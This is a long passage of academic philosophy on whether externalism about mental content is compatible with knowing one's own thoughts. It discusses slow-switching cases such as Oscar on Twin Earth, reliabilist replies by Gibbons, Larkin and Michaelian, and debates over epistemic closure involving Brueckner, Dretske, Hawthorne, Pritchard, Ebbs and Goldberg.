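Gibbons explains why such a process would be reliable. He first distinguishes having a good reason to believe something from believing it for that reason. A man may have seen a notice that his train is late but believe that it is late only because he read a horoscope about delays. The notice does not justify his belief, because it did not help cause the belief. Similarly, a pain justifies the belief that one is in pain only if it helps cause that belief, and Gibbons thinks a thought justifies the belief that one is having it in the same way.

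He proposes that a thought is conscious only if it causes the thinker to believe that he is having it. Having the belief is not enough. Someone who reads Freud and concludes that he has a hidden desire has not made the desire conscious, and neither would a neuroscientist who implanted the belief in him. The belief is not usually conscious itself, so it does not have to cause a further belief, and there is no regress.

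Gibbons explains how the thought passes its content on to the belief by describing someone walking around the kitchen looking for water. The walking counts as a search for water because the desires and beliefs that cause it are about water, and the person doesn't have to inspect those states first. Likewise, Oscar's belief about his thought is about water because a water thought caused it. Boghossian had argued that people can't tell what a thought is about from its intrinsic features, just as they can't tell what his look-alike coins are worth by examining the metal. If Gibbons is right, they don't need to, because the same causal history determines what the belief is about and justifies it.

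Gibbons uses decoy ducks to explain why a relevant alternative need not be a threat. A visitor who sees a real duck on a pond full of lifelike decoys is in Henry's position and doesn't know that it is a duck. A second visitor, at a pond where the decoys are crude, would have recognised a decoy as a decoy, so he knows that he sees a duck even if he never stops to rule decoys out. Gibbons compares Oscar to the second visitor because, if Oscar had been thinking about twater, he would have correctly believed that he was. Unlike Oscar, the second visitor would notice a swap, as Bartholain's expert on crows would. But Gibbons thinks knowledge requires only that a person is not right by accident, and Oscar is not right by accident.

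In 1980, Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to reliabilism. He imagined a man who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think that he has it, and whose power makes him believe that the President is in New York. Many philosophers deny that this belief is justified, however reliable the power is. Gibbons has a partial answer in the case of thoughts. He says that people can learn that the process producing beliefs about their own thoughts is reliable just by reflecting on what conscious thoughts do, so his account should also satisfy those who think that knowledge requires *known* reliability. But few people have reflected on this, so most people are at most in a position to know that they are reliable, which the clairvoyant is not.

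Gibbons can also explain knowledge of past thoughts, which Burge's guarantee does not cover. Suppose Oscar has both concepts and says on Twin Earth, "Last year I thought there was water in front of me." If he is expressing a belief that was caused by last year's thought and preserved in memory, the belief is about water and is true. But if he says it because he is looking at twater and assumes he had the same thought last year, he has inferred a belief about twater, and it is false. He may not be able to tell which he is doing. Gibbons replies that he set out to save only direct self-knowledge, and that beliefs based on inference are only as good as their evidence.

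Gibbons accepts the odd result that a traveller who learns of the switches no longer knows what he was thinking last year, because he has learned something true about it. Once someone tells Oscar that he has used "water" for two liquids, he stops treating everything he believed about "water" as evidence about a single thing. Gibbons argues that Oscar thereby acquires two new concepts and can no longer think his old thoughts, though he still knows what he is thinking now.

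Gibbons acknowledges a gap in the account. A thought might cause a belief in ways that would not pass on the thought's content, and he does not say which ways would.

### Introspection as an ordinary way of knowing

Sawyer (1999), in *An externalist account of introspective knowledge*, replies to the sceptic who claims that nobody could know by introspection a thought whose content depends on the surroundings. She argues that this sceptic tacitly assumes that introspective knowledge is very different from other knowledge. On her reliabilist model, it is one kind of knowledge among others, and the mere possibility of error does not defeat it. Similarly, the conceivable possibility that they are hallucinating a kettle does not lead people to deny that they know where it is.

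This deals well with the sceptic's general claim, since Ruth is a counterexample to it. But for Oscar, the twater thought is a relevant alternative. To defend him, a reliabilist has to add that if he had had the twater thought, he would have been right about that too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jessica Brown's book *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge* (2004) both among works that treat slow switching as ordinarily irrelevant to what people know and among works that question whether a relevant switch would undermine self-knowledge. Anti-individualism is another name for externalism. The two replies are easy to combine if reliability means success over a range of situations. The range for Ruth includes no twater thoughts, while the range for Oscar does, but his judgments are true in those situations too. So a reliabilist can accept that relevance matters and still credit both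 of them with knowledge.

Michaelian describes Brown as one of the few philosophers who have asked directly what this sort of epistemology implies for people's special access to their own minds. Brown's earlier paper, from 2000, applied the question to object-dependent thoughts, which a person can have only if the thing they are about exists. These are a harder case for reliabilists than thoughts about water. A thirsty man who sees a mirage may judge that he is thinking "that pool is deep." If that thought requires a real pool, he is not having it, and his judgment is wrong even though he is introspecting as well as anyone could.

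### Larkin on introspection that can go wrong

Gibbons holds that a belief about a present thought cannot get its content wrong if the thought causes it in the usual way. Larkin, in *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, thinks reliabilists should make a weaker claim. His own view, which he calls contingent reliabilism, is that the mechanisms that produce introspective judgments are in fact reliable, though they might not have been, and that this reliability is enough to warrant the judgments. On this view, a warranted judgment that is also true is knowledge.

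Larkin objects to views like Gibbons's on the ground that a state does not in general take its content from whatever caused it. Someone who glimpses a horse on a dark night may think, "There's a cow." If the cause of the thought determined its content, the thought would be about a horse, and nobody could misidentify anything. Larkin sees no good reason to make an exception for judgments about one's own thoughts. He suggests that their content depends instead on the function of the mechanism that produces them. Similarly, a fuel gauge reading of "empty" means that the tank is empty because the gauge's function is to show the fuel level, even when a loose wire moved the needle.

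Larkin can then answer the discrimination argument by saying that Oscar needs no evidence that he isn't thinking the twater thought, because a reliable mechanism lets him rule that thought out in the externalist sense.

In *Concepts and Introspection*, Larkin goes further and argues that externalists *must* allow for brute errors about content. He reached a similar conclusion in his dissertation, *Externalism, Introspection, and Reliable Self-Knowledge* (1998), where he defended the view of Locke and Kant that introspection is like sense perception. His argument is about Bob, a switched traveller who has acquired a new concept without realising it. To explain why Bob doesn't realise it, Larkin imagines a teacher whose student Sherry is replaced halfway through the term by her twin, Terry. The teacher sees Terry and is aware *of* her, but is never aware *that* Terry is in the class, because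 he always takes her for Sherry. Likewise, Bob is aware of his new concept but is not aware that he has it, because he always takes it for his old one. Larkin holds that Bob would be aware that he has it if his introspective judgments correctly represented the thoughts in which he uses it, so he concludes that those judgments are wrong.

If this is right, the numerical illustration fails. After a single move from Earth to Twin Earth, only Oscar's 1,000 judgments on Earth would be true, so a reliabilist could not easily say that he knows his thoughts on Twin Earth. Larkin would then be defending reliabilism about self-knowledge in general by giving up the case that started the debate.

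But the comparison with the teacher is doubtful. When the teacher says that Sherry has her hand up, he is wrong because "Sherry" is still Sherry's name. Bob's word "water", however, has acquired a new meaning, and Larkin agrees that Bob can use the new concept to think and talk about the local liquid. It is hard to see why Bob could not also use it in the judgment "I am thinking that water is wet". And if the new concept has replaced the old one, which Larkin leaves open, Bob can no longer think the old content, so he can't wrongly ascribe it to himself.

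Larkin answers that Bob lacks a concept *of* his new concept. He allows that having such a concept could mean being able to use the new concept in thoughts about thoughts, but Bob seems to have that ability. It could instead mean being able to tell thoughts that involve the new concept from thoughts that don't, which Bob can't do. But then Larkin is assuming that a person can correctly represent a thought only if he can tell it apart from its twin, which is very close to the requirement that the incompatibilist was supposed to defend.

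Larkin also wants to explain why introspection seems more secure than perception if both can go wrong. In *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, he argues that nobody could ever have a good reason, from his own point of view, to doubt an introspective judgment. To doubt it rationally, he would have to be aware of beliefs that conflict with it, and he could be aware of them only by introspection. Larkin thinks that no faculty can give a person rational grounds for doubting its own judgments. This seems too strong, since a person who misreads a distant sign can correct the mistake by looking again. And if a trustworthy friend tells Oscar that he has been switched, Oscar may need introspection to notice that he believes her, but his reason for doubt is what she told him.

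### The step that the causal reply blocks

Michaelian separates the causal part of these accounts from everything else. His reconstruction of the slow-switching argument grants that externalism is true, that someone has switched Oscar to Twin Earth and back, and that the twater thought is a relevant alternative for him. Its next step is that introspection does not allow Oscar to rule this alternative out. The causal reply accepts everything before that step and denies that the step follows:

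1. If someone has a thought with a certain content and introspects, the thought reliably causes her to believe that she has a thought with that content.
2. So if Oscar had been thinking that twater is wet and had introspected, he would probably have believed that he was thinking that twater is wet.
3. If counterfactual reliabilism is true, Oscar therefore probably knows that he is thinking that water is wet.
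4. If process reliabilism is true, Oscar knows it, because a reliable process produced his belief, and the belief is true and not a Gettier case.

The second step includes "probably" because the first step is only that introspection is reliable. So the reply does not need Burge's claim that the judgment contains the thought, and an occasional error would not refute it.

Michaelian stresses that the reply shows only that Oscar's case does not refute self-knowledge, not that anyone has self-knowledge. But he thinks the reply's first step also supports an argument that introspective beliefs are justified, as modest Cartesianism claims. If thoughts reliably cause true beliefs about their contents, then introspection is a reliable process, and process reliabilism implies that the beliefs it produces are justified.

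Michaelian regards the first step as uncontroversial. Many incompatibilists could accept it, since they usually agree that Oscar is right about what he is thinking. But they deny that being reliably right is enough for knowledge, and here Michaelian simply assumes that one of the two kinds of reliabilism is true. Boghossian wanted to know what entitles Oscar to one conclusion about his thought rather than another. The causal reply doesn't provide such an entitlement, since on that account Oscar can know what he is thinking without one.

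Michaelian considers the objection that a reliabilist who argues this way abandons the idea of ruling out alternatives instead of showing that Oscar can rule them out. He suggests that ruling out an alternative may require only being in a position to know that it is false, and that Oscar may be in that position. He adds that his main argument would hold even if the objection were correct.

### Nick and Nora

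In 2002, Brie Gertler argued from a compatibilist position that the causal reply makes self-knowledge too much like knowledge of other people. Michaelian discusses her objection at length.

Nick is an alcoholic whose favourite drink is gin. Nora is a neuroscientist of the future and his sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous. She has identified the brain state that realises Nick's thoughts about gin and built a device that connects his brain to hers. Whenever Nick thinks about gin, the device reliably causes Nora to believe that he is thinking about gin. At all other times, it prevents her from believing this.

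When Nick introspects, he too believes that he is thinking about gin. His thought has caused both beliefs, and Gertler says that Nora's method is no more prone to error than his. If reliable causation is all that justifies Nick's belief, Nora's is equally justified. Gertler rejects this conclusion. She holds that people's properly introspected beliefs about their occurrent thoughts are necessarily better justified than anyone else's beliefs about those thoughts, a view Michaelian calls intermediate Cartesianism. She therefore prefers an account like Burge's, on which Nick's judgment contains his thought. She argues that Nora's belief can't contain Nick's thought, because two people can't share a single occurrent thought.

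Michaelian concedes that reliabilism cannot give Nick this advantage, but he argues that Gertler's own account can't either. He changes the story so that Nora disables Nick's capacity for introspection and has the device produce Nick's beliefs about his gin thoughts as well as her own. Nick and Nora now stand in the same causal relation to his thought, so Gertler would have to say that neither belief contains it. Yet Nick's evidence is the same as before, and his belief is just as reliable. The only thing missing is the part of the brain that normally produces such beliefs. Michaelian says that to insist that only this part can pass on content is "to make introspection into a sort of magic". He concludes that if Nick's belief contains his thought in the original story, Nora's does too.

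This implies that one of Nora's thoughts is partly in Nick's head. Michaelian defends the idea by appealing to Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a man with Alzheimer's disease could have beliefs stored in a notebook he always carries. Michaelian admits that Nora's case is more outlandish, and that Nora, unlike the man with his notebook, doesn't automatically endorse what she finds in Nick's head.

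He also suspects that the case of Nick and Nora is a counterexample to Gertler's view. One could easily make Nora's device more reliable than Nick's introspection and give her better evidence. Nick would then not be the best judge of whether he is thinking about gin. Michaelian suggests that this conclusion seems wrong to some people because nobody has such a device in real life, and people usually know their own thoughts better than others do.

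His answer is convincing if Nick never leaves Earth, but slow switching raises a problem for it. Suppose Nick has recently returned from Twin Earth, where the drink called "gin" is a look-alike, tgin. For a while, he still has tgin thoughts. Externalists will say that the brain state that used to realise his gin thoughts now realises these. The device detects this state and presumably causes Nora to believe that Nick is thinking about gin, since she has spent her life among people who drink gin. Her belief would then be false, while Nick's own belief about what he is thinking would be true.

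Michaelian sees the problem and replies that Nora's belief inherits the tgin content from Nick's thought. This follows from his principle that equivalent causes pass on content equally. But it means that Nora can acquire a concept of tgin through a wire, without having encountered the drink or met anyone who knows that it exists. An externalist might accept that, since people do pick up concepts from one another. Someone who finds it incredible has a reason to think that Nick's way of knowing does have an advantage in the circumstances that the discrimination argument is about. That advantage would not help the incompatibilist, though, because it would consist in Nick's being right about his thoughts throughout the switches.

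### Which process is introspection?

A process reliabilist still has to say which type of process produced a given belief. This is the generality problem, which Richard Feldman raised in 1985 and developed with Earl Conee in 1998. Each belief comes from a single event, which is reliable or unreliable only as an instance of some type, and every event belongs to many types. Michaelian's example is his belief that the words "generality problem" are on his screen. The process that produced it could be described as taking his visual experience at face value, doing so after a whole day at the screen, or doing so after a whole day at the screen on a Saturday. Some of these types may be reliable and others not.

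The same problem arises for Henry. His process is reliable if we describe it as recognising large objects in good light, but it yields only one true belief in ten if we describe it as recognising barns in this district. In the Oscar example, all 2,000 of his judgments about what he is now thinking are true. Suppose he also makes 2,000 comparisons between thoughts from the whole period, about half of them true. If judging and comparing count as one process, "reflecting on his thoughts", only about three-quarters of its results are true, and the figure would fall towards a half if he made many more comparisons.

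Psychologists have found errors that could lower the reliability of introspection. When people choose from a row of identical objects, they tend to pick the one on the right. An irrelevant number that they have just heard influences their estimates, and they tend to look for evidence in favour of what they already believe. In each case, people miss the influence, and when they introspect, it even seems to them that there was none. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed in 1977 that people work out what happened in their own minds by applying a theory, which is often mistaken.

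These errors concern the causes of people's choices and opinions, not the contents of their present thoughts, so a counterfactual reliabilist can largely ignore them. Nozick's version mentions methods of forming beliefs, so it also faces a generality problem, but Michaelian thinks this does little harm as long as introspection is reliable about present contents. The errors are a greater problem for a process reliabilist, because if one unreliable process produces beliefs about both causes and contents, even true beliefs about contents are unjustified.

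To decide whether there is one process or two, Michaelian adopts William Alston's proposal that the relevant type is the psychological mechanism that produced the belief. That makes the question empirical. He considers the main theories of how people detect mental states:

- On one version of the theory theory, people detect their own thoughts exactly as they detect other people's, by applying a theory to what they observe.
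- On a second version, a special mechanism also gives them access to their own current thoughts.
- On the simulation theory, people understand others by using their own minds as a model, and so need some other way to detect their own current thoughts.
- On the mixed theory of Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, a monitoring mechanism takes a belief that *p* and produces the belief "I believe that *p*".

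All but the first involve a separate mechanism for a person's own current thoughts. Michaelian argues that this mechanism is reliable and did not cause the errors in the experiments. He tentatively concludes that process reliabilism implies modest Cartesianism.

Michaelian's case against the first theory is weaker than the rest. He rejects it largely because it would not make people reliable enough about their own current thoughts, but the theories disagree about how reliable people are and what makes them so. The first theory also still has defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers argued in 2011 that people attribute thoughts to themselves by interpreting sensory input, as they do with other people, though the input may include sensations from their own bodies. Michaelian had tentatively counted Carruthers's earlier work as support for a special mechanism.

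If Carruthers is right, a process reliabilist can't rely on a separate mechanism to protect beliefs about content from the errors that psychologists have found. Oscar might still be right about what he is thinking. Suppose he hears the words "water is wet" in his head and interprets them as he now uses them. Under replacement, he has only one concept that "water" could express, so he gets the content right. Under addition, he has two and might choose the wrong one. How often he chose wrongly would depend on how well he used clues such as the topic he had been thinking about, and nobody could work that out from the story of the switches alone.

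## Whether knowing one thinks about water entails knowing one does not think about twater

Oscar's judgment would have been true whichever thought he was having, so the incompatibilist still needs a reason to say that he must rule out the twin thought. In papers from 1990 and 1994, Anthony Brueckner based such a reason on closure, the principle that whoever knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, is in a position to know the other. For example, a woman who knows that she has two brothers can work out that she is not an only child. Brueckner argued that someone who knows he is thinking about water should likewise be able to work out that he is not thinking about twater.

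### The derivation

In a passage that *Deference and Self-Knowledge* quotes, Brueckner considers his own thought that some water is dripping. Applied to the thought that water is wet, his argument runs:

1. If I know that I am thinking that water is wet, then I know that I am not thinking, instead, that twater is wet.
2. I do not know that I am not thinking that twater is wet.
3. So I do not know that I am thinking that water is wet.

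The first premise relies on closure. Brueckner supports the second premise by appealing to externalism, arguing that if he were on Twin Earth thinking about twater, things would seem exactly as they do now.

Sceptics about the external world use the same pattern of argument. In *Critical Notice of Brueckner's Essays on Skepticism*, Gerken (2011) sets out the version that recurs in Brueckner's work. A person claims to know, for example, that she is sitting down. She knows that if she is sitting down, she is not a brain in a vat that a computer is feeding false experiences. By closure, she knows she is sitting down only if she can know she is not such a brain. The sceptic says she can't know this, and concludes that she doesn't know she is sitting down.

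Neither of Brueckner's premises is about travel or relevance, so his argument applies to Ruth as much as to Oscar. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* replies that a person can know that he is seeing his parents even though he could not tell them from their counterparts on Twin Earth, because the counterparts are not relevant alternatives. But if the people he sees are his parents, they are not the counterparts, and a defender of closure will ask whether he also knows that they are not the counterparts. A relevance theorist must either say that he does or give up closure.

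### Repairing the entailment

Without the word "instead", the entailment fails, because the chemist who has worked on both planets can think about both liquids at once.

If "thinking" means only having a thought with a given content, nobody can judge "I am not thinking that twater is wet" without thinking that twater is wet. The judgment therefore makes itself false, like the written sentence "I have not written the word 'twater'," and nobody could know it to be true. Brueckner's second premise, as he words it, leaves out the "instead" that his first premise includes, so it is true for this reason, which has nothing to do with externalism.

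The argument can avoid both problems by speaking of a single thought and its content:

1. Suppose I know from the armchair that this very thought has the content that water is wet.
2. I know from the armchair that if it has that content, it does not have the content that twater is wet.
3. By closure, I am in a position to know from the armchair that this very thought does not have the content that twater is wet.
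4. But I am not in a position to know that from the armchair.
5. So I do not know from the armchair that this very thought has the content that water is wet.

The chemist is no longer a counterexample, because she has two thoughts with one content each. The entailment now depends on the assumptions that a single occurrence of a thought has only one content and that the two contents differ, both of which Burge accepts.

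The repaired argument also needs closure to hold for armchair knowledge. Crispin Wright (2022), in *Closure and transmission again*, points out that ordinary closure requires only that the consequences of what someone knows be knowable somehow. Ruth might meet this requirement with her general knowledge of space travel, which she does not have from the armchair.

Some ways of knowing a fact don't extend to all its consequences. In *The Case against Closure*, Dretske (2014) describes a guest at a party who sees that there is wine left in a bottle. He can't see that it isn't coloured water, which would look the same, but he knows it is wine because he tasted it earlier. Perhaps Ruth similarly knows by reflection that she is thinking about water, but needs her general knowledge to rule out twater. But then a child who knew nothing about space travel might not know that she was thinking about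 water, and few compatibilists would want to say that. The incompatibilist's principle is also plausible in its own right, since one can make a deduction without investigating one's surroundings.

### Dretske and the painted mule

Dretske rejected closure in *Epistemic Operators* (1970), long before anyone used the principle against externalists. The zebra example comes from that paper. A boy at the zoo asks his father what some striped animals are, and the father tells him they are zebras. Most people would say that the father knows this, because he knows what zebras look like, he is at the city zoo, and the sign on the pen says "Zebras". If the animals are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo authorities have cleverly disguised. But disguised mules would look the same, the sign would be the same, and the father has made no special check. Dretske concluded that the father knows the animals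 are zebras without knowing that they are not disguised mules, even though he knows that the first entails the second.

In his later essay, Dretske compares knowing with regretting. Tom regrets drinking three martinis last night. He knows this implies that he drank something, but he does not regret drinking something. Dretske asks why knowledge should extend to every known consequence if regret does not. He allows that knowledge extends to most of them. Someone who can see that there are biscuits in a jar can also see that the jar is not empty. But no amount of looking in the jar could establish what he calls heavyweight implications, such as that there is a material world. He thinks that if ordinary knowledge required knowing these, we would know almost nothing, so we must choose between scepticism and giving up closure.

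A compatibilist who follows Dretske can accept that Ruth does not know that her thought is not about twater, and still say that she knows it is about water. For Dretske, a reason for believing something is conclusive if one would not have had it unless the belief were true. Suppose Ruth's reason for believing that her thought is about water is how things seem to her when she reflects. If she had not been thinking that water is wet, she would have been thinking about lunch or the weather, and things would have seemed different. Her reason is therefore conclusive. But it is not a conclusive reason for believing that she is not thinking about twater, because if she had been, things would have seemed the same.

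Denying closure in this way does not help Oscar if he constantly travels between the planets. If he were not having a water thought, he might well be on Twin Earth having a twater thought, and everything would seem the same to him. So he lacks a conclusive reason even for believing that he is thinking about water. Denying closure therefore saves the self-knowledge of the same people as the relevance reply does.

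The result is different if Oscar's reason is his self-verifying judgment. He could not have made that judgment unless he was having a water thought, and he would not have made it if he had been having a twater thought instead. The judgment is therefore a conclusive reason to believe both that he is thinking about water and that he is not thinking about twater, so closure does not fail here. Dretske does say that evidence for a claim never supports everything the claim implies, but he sets aside evidence that logically guarantees its conclusion, because nobody has such evidence about the material world, the past or other minds. A self-verifying judgment does guarantee its own truth. A note in *Epistemic Operators* similarly suggests that one might want to exempt immediate knowledge of one's own psychological states from a causal account of knowledge. Dretske's reasons for denying closure about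 zebras therefore don't automatically apply to thoughts.

### The cost of giving up closure

Many philosophers find the denial of closure incredible. Keith DeRose called its results "abominable". His example is someone who says he knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless brain in a vat. The equivalent for thoughts sounds at least as bad: "I know that I am thinking about water, but I don't know that I'm not thinking about twater."

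Dretske replies that a statement can sound absurd and still be true. It sounds absurd to say that a refrigerator is empty but has lots of things in it, because people who talk about what is in a refrigerator normally mean food. But a refrigerator with no food in it can still contain plenty of gas molecules. Similarly, he thinks, someone who mentions brains in vats raises a possibility that people ordinarily set aside when they claim to know things.

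In a response published with Dretske's essay, John Hawthorne objects that rules of conversation might explain why people avoid saying something true, but not why they *believe* that someone knows a thing when they think he has deduced it from something else he knows.

Hawthorne also argues that Dretske has to give up more than closure. Hawthorne's example is a glass of wine, but his reasoning applies equally to thoughts. Consider these two claims:

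- I am thinking that water is wet.
- I am thinking that water is wet, and I am not thinking that twater is wet instead.

The claim that Ruth is thinking about water is equivalent to the claim that she is thinking about water and not about twater instead, since if she were thinking about twater instead, she would not be thinking about water. It is very plausible that someone who knows a claim can come to know an equivalent one by deducing it, and that someone who knows two things together can come to know each separately. If so, and if Ruth knows that she is thinking about water, she can also know that she is not thinking about twater instead. Dretske's reasons for denying closure don't count against the first principle, so he has to reject the second. Hawthorne considers this a considerable disadvantage of Dretske's view but not a refutation. De Brasi argues in *Closure Intuitions and Restriction*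 that ordinary intuitions do not count against restricting closure.

Even if Dretske is right, a sceptic can do without closure. Gerken reports that Brueckner formulated a replacement, the underdetermination principle:

- If a person's evidence for believing something does not favour it over an incompatible hypothesis, she lacks justification for believing it.

If Ruth's evidence is how her thought seems to her, it does not favour the hypothesis that she is thinking about water over the hypothesis that she is thinking about twater. By this principle, she is then not justified in believing that she is thinking about water. The sceptic reaches this conclusion without first asking whether she knows that she is not thinking about twater.

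But the principle assumes that all justification comes from evidence. Gerken notes that a reliabilist could reject it for that reason, and so could Burge, who holds that people are entitled to their self-verifying judgments without evidence. Brueckner himself suspected that a sceptic who uses the principle is really complaining that people's evidence does not guarantee the truth of their beliefs, which would be an odd complaint about a judgment that cannot be false.

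### Keeping closure

Many philosophers who keep closure say that the zoo visitor knows the animals are not painted mules. Stine held that she could know an animal was a zebra without looking for a paint can or trying paint remover on it. In an honest zoo, she thought, she did not need to bother rejecting the hypothesis that it was disguised. Dretske lists Stine among those who keep closure by letting the standards for knowledge vary with context. He finds it preposterous to say that someone knows she is not being deceived when she has no identifiable way of knowing it, and calls this "chutzpah, not philosophy".

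His complaint has less force against a compatibilist who relies on self-verifying judgments. Suppose a philosopher has told Ruth about Twin Earth and taught her the word "twater". She judges, "I am thinking that water is wet, and not, instead, that twater is wet." The first half of the judgment contains a water thought, so it is true. The second half is then also true, because it only denies that she is having the twater thought without having the water thought. If self-verifying judgments are knowledge, she can therefore know the negative claim.

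Ruth's double on Twin Earth could use the same words to make a true judgment about her own thought, because she would use "water" for the liquid in her taps and "twater" for the liquid on Earth. Everything seems the same to both women, but this does not show that either is wrong about her thought or could easily have been wrong.

Ruth may seem to have learned very little. A passenger who wakes up on a train at an unfamiliar station knows that he is *here* and not at some other station, but this won't help him find his way home. Similarly, Ruth can't tell from her negative judgment which planet she is on or what her taps contain. The incompatibilist might say that these are the things she needed to know.

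Closure requires Ruth to know that she is not thinking about twater only if she knows that thinking about water entails this. Suppose she thinks of twater as XYZ. She can't know from the armchair that her thought is not about XYZ. But she also can't know from the armchair that a thought about water is not a thought about XYZ, since it took chemistry to show that water is something else. So the argument lacks the known entailment it needs. Bartholain's description of the twin thought, as the thought of a double whose surroundings may or may not differ from one's own, has the same problem. If the double's surroundings might be the same as Ruth's, she doesn't know that the double's thought has a different content. To succeed, the incompatibilist needs a description of twater under which Ruth knows from the armchair that it is not water but can't know from the armchair that she is not thinking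 about it, and such a description is hard to find.

Brueckner can still object that a self-verifying judgment is infallible without being knowledge. If he is right, Ruth does not know that she is not thinking about twater instead of water. But for the same reason, she does not know that she is thinking about water, and this conclusion does not depend on closure. Someone who thinks such judgments *are* knowledge can use closure to argue from Ruth's knowledge that she is thinking about water to her knowledge that she is not thinking about twater instead. Closure connects the two claims but does not determine whether Ruth knows both or neither.

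### Favouring evidence

Duncan Pritchard defends a different way of keeping closure. In *Relevant Alternatives, Perceptual Knowledge and Discrimination* (2010), he distinguishes two kinds of support for a belief. Discriminating support enables a person to tell one thing from another. Favouring support gives her reason to believe one hypothesis over another, even if she can't tell them apart. The zoo visitor can't tell a zebra from a well-painted mule by looking. But he may know that painting mules would be a lot of trouble, that the zoo would gain little and that somebody would probably expose the fraud, which gives him reason to believe that the animals are not painted mules. Pritchard argues that overlooking the distinction makes perceptual knowledge seem more closely tied to discrimination than it is. Carter and Pritchard later developed this approach in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant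 Alternatives*.

Dretske objects to such reasoning. The visitor thinks fraud improbable because of what he takes himself to know about zoos, and a complete sceptic would dispute that too. Even a very low probability of fraud may not be enough for him to know that there is none. Someone with a lottery ticket knows that he is extremely unlikely to win, but that doesn't mean he knows he will lose.

Ruth's general knowledge of space travel is favouring evidence of this kind. It is empirical, and it bears only indirectly on what she is thinking. Her double has equally good evidence that nobody has switched *her*, and that evidence does not favour water over twater. At most, such evidence gives each woman reason to believe that her word "water" still means what it always did.

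Oscar is worse off than Ruth. Before anyone tells him about his travels, he has the same general evidence as she does, but it supports the false conclusion that he has never left home. If someone has brought him back to Earth for long enough that his word means what it meant in childhood, his belief that it does is true only by luck. Once he learns of the switches, he loses even this misleading support.

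From the armchair, only Oscar's judgment about his own thought seems to favour water over twater. This judgment does not serve as evidence in the way that the zoo visitor's knowledge of zoos does, because Oscar does not first notice that he has made it and then infer what he is thinking. Pritchard's distinction therefore gives compatibilists little new support for armchair self-knowledge. It does help them explain why an inability to tell two thoughts apart does not by itself show that a person cannot know which one he is having.

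### Whether the thinker can state the doubt

Before the philosopher taught her the word, Ruth had no concept of twater, so she could not have deduced that she was not thinking about it. Closure is about what people can deduce. Hawthorne's preferred version applies only to someone who competently deduces a conclusion and comes to believe it as a result, so it implies nothing about a person who lacks the concepts to frame the conclusion. Boghossian had argued that a man with no concept of counterfeit money may still fail to know that his coin is genuine, but that reasonable point is about ruling out alternatives, not deduction.

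An Oscar with two concepts has a different problem, because he expresses both of them with the word "water". To state the entailment, he would have to say, "If this is the thought that water is wet, then it is not the thought that water is wet," which he would reject as a contradiction. Hawthorne discusses a similar case in which someone hears about Fred Paderevski from two people and does not realise that they are talking about the same man. The hearer may know facts that jointly entail something about Fred's family without being able to draw the conclusion. Oscar could draw his conclusion once somebody gave him a second word, but until then closure does not apply to him.

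Gary Ebbs makes a more radical objection, that nobody can coherently raise the doubt about himself. In *Debating Self-Knowledge*, a collection of their exchanges, Brueckner and Ebbs define minimal self-knowledge as knowing, without empirical investigation, what thoughts one's own utterances express. Ebbs argues that a sceptic must use words to challenge this knowledge and take for granted that he is competent to use them. This competence requires some background beliefs about the world. Once the sceptic relies on those beliefs, Ebbs says, he can't make sense of the claim that he may actually be in a world where his words express different thoughts.

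Brueckner replied that a person can know he has given a sound argument for scepticism without knowing which thoughts its sentences express. For instance, the argument might be sound whichever of the candidate thoughts they express. Ebbs answered that externalism allows for strange worlds in which the same sentences would express an unsound argument. By Brueckner's own standards, nobody can know without investigation that he is not in one of these worlds. Brueckner also suggested that a self-undermining argument could still work as a reductio, by showing that the assumption of self-knowledge leads to its own denial, but Ebbs rejected this too.

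Ebbs's objection is stronger against Brueckner's original wording, in which a thinker doubts his own present thought, than against a version in which someone else describes Oscar. A narrator on Earth who takes the meanings of her own words for granted can coherently say that Oscar does not know what he is thinking. Similarly, an unconscious person cannot report that he is unconscious, but others can truly report it. So even if Oscar cannot state the doubt about himself, it does not follow that he knows what he is thinking.

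The self-knowledge that Ebbs defends may also depend more on the world than Descartes wanted. It requires no investigation, but on Ebbs's account even raising the question presupposes some beliefs about one's surroundings. Externalists who compare self-knowledge with perception could accept this dependence.

### Brueckner's later position

Brueckner was not consistently opposed to armchair self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts his papers of 1990 and 1994 with his work of 2010. According to Gerken, he defended the compatibility of externalism and privileged access against the argument that an externalist could deduce facts about his surroundings from his thoughts. Brueckner replied that externalism does not imply that anyone who thinks about water has been in contact with it. People can have concepts that refer to nothing, as chemists once did with phlogiston, and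 reflection alone can't establish that the concept of water is not another such case.

He also became more cautious in judging sceptical arguments in general. In the last essay of the collection, he considered whether the sceptic's argument ultimately depends on requiring that a person's justification guarantee the truth of her belief. He concluded that it was not entirely clear whether the sceptic could answer this charge.

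In his exchanges with Ebbs, Brueckner still held that the doubt about one's own thoughts is coherent. He called it a powerful prima facie worry that arises in some sceptical contexts if externalism is true. Further argument might remove a prima facie worry, so this claim is weaker than the conclusion of the 1990 argument, that the thinker does not know what he is thinking.

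## What it takes to know what one is thinking

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that Oscar's judgments about his present thoughts are true, and that he can't tell his water thoughts from his twater thoughts by comparing them. They disagree about whether someone in that position knows what he is thinking. It is easy to say that he does if he has never heard of Twin Earth, because he then has no doubts to answer. In papers from 1997 and 1999, Sanford Goldberg developed an argument that applies to a traveller who does have doubts.

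### The informed traveller

Suppose a friend Oscar has every reason to trust tells him about Twin Earth. She says someone has moved him between there and Earth several times, always leaving him long enough for his word "water" to take on the local meaning. She doesn't know when he was moved or which planet he is on now. Oscar judges, "I am thinking that water is wet." He realises that this sentence could report a thought about either of two liquids, and he can't tell which by reflection.

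The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the principle behind Goldberg's argument:

- If a person recognises that there is more than one relevant interpretation of what she says or believes, and she has nothing to decide between them, she does not know the content of what she says or believes.

Oscar recognises two interpretations, and his history makes both relevant. He could decide between them with a chemist's help, but not from the armchair. So, by the principle, he does not know from the armchair what he is thinking. The argument doesn't depend on any assumption about memory. A compatibilist also can't reply that twin thoughts are usually irrelevant, because this one is relevant and Oscar knows that it is.

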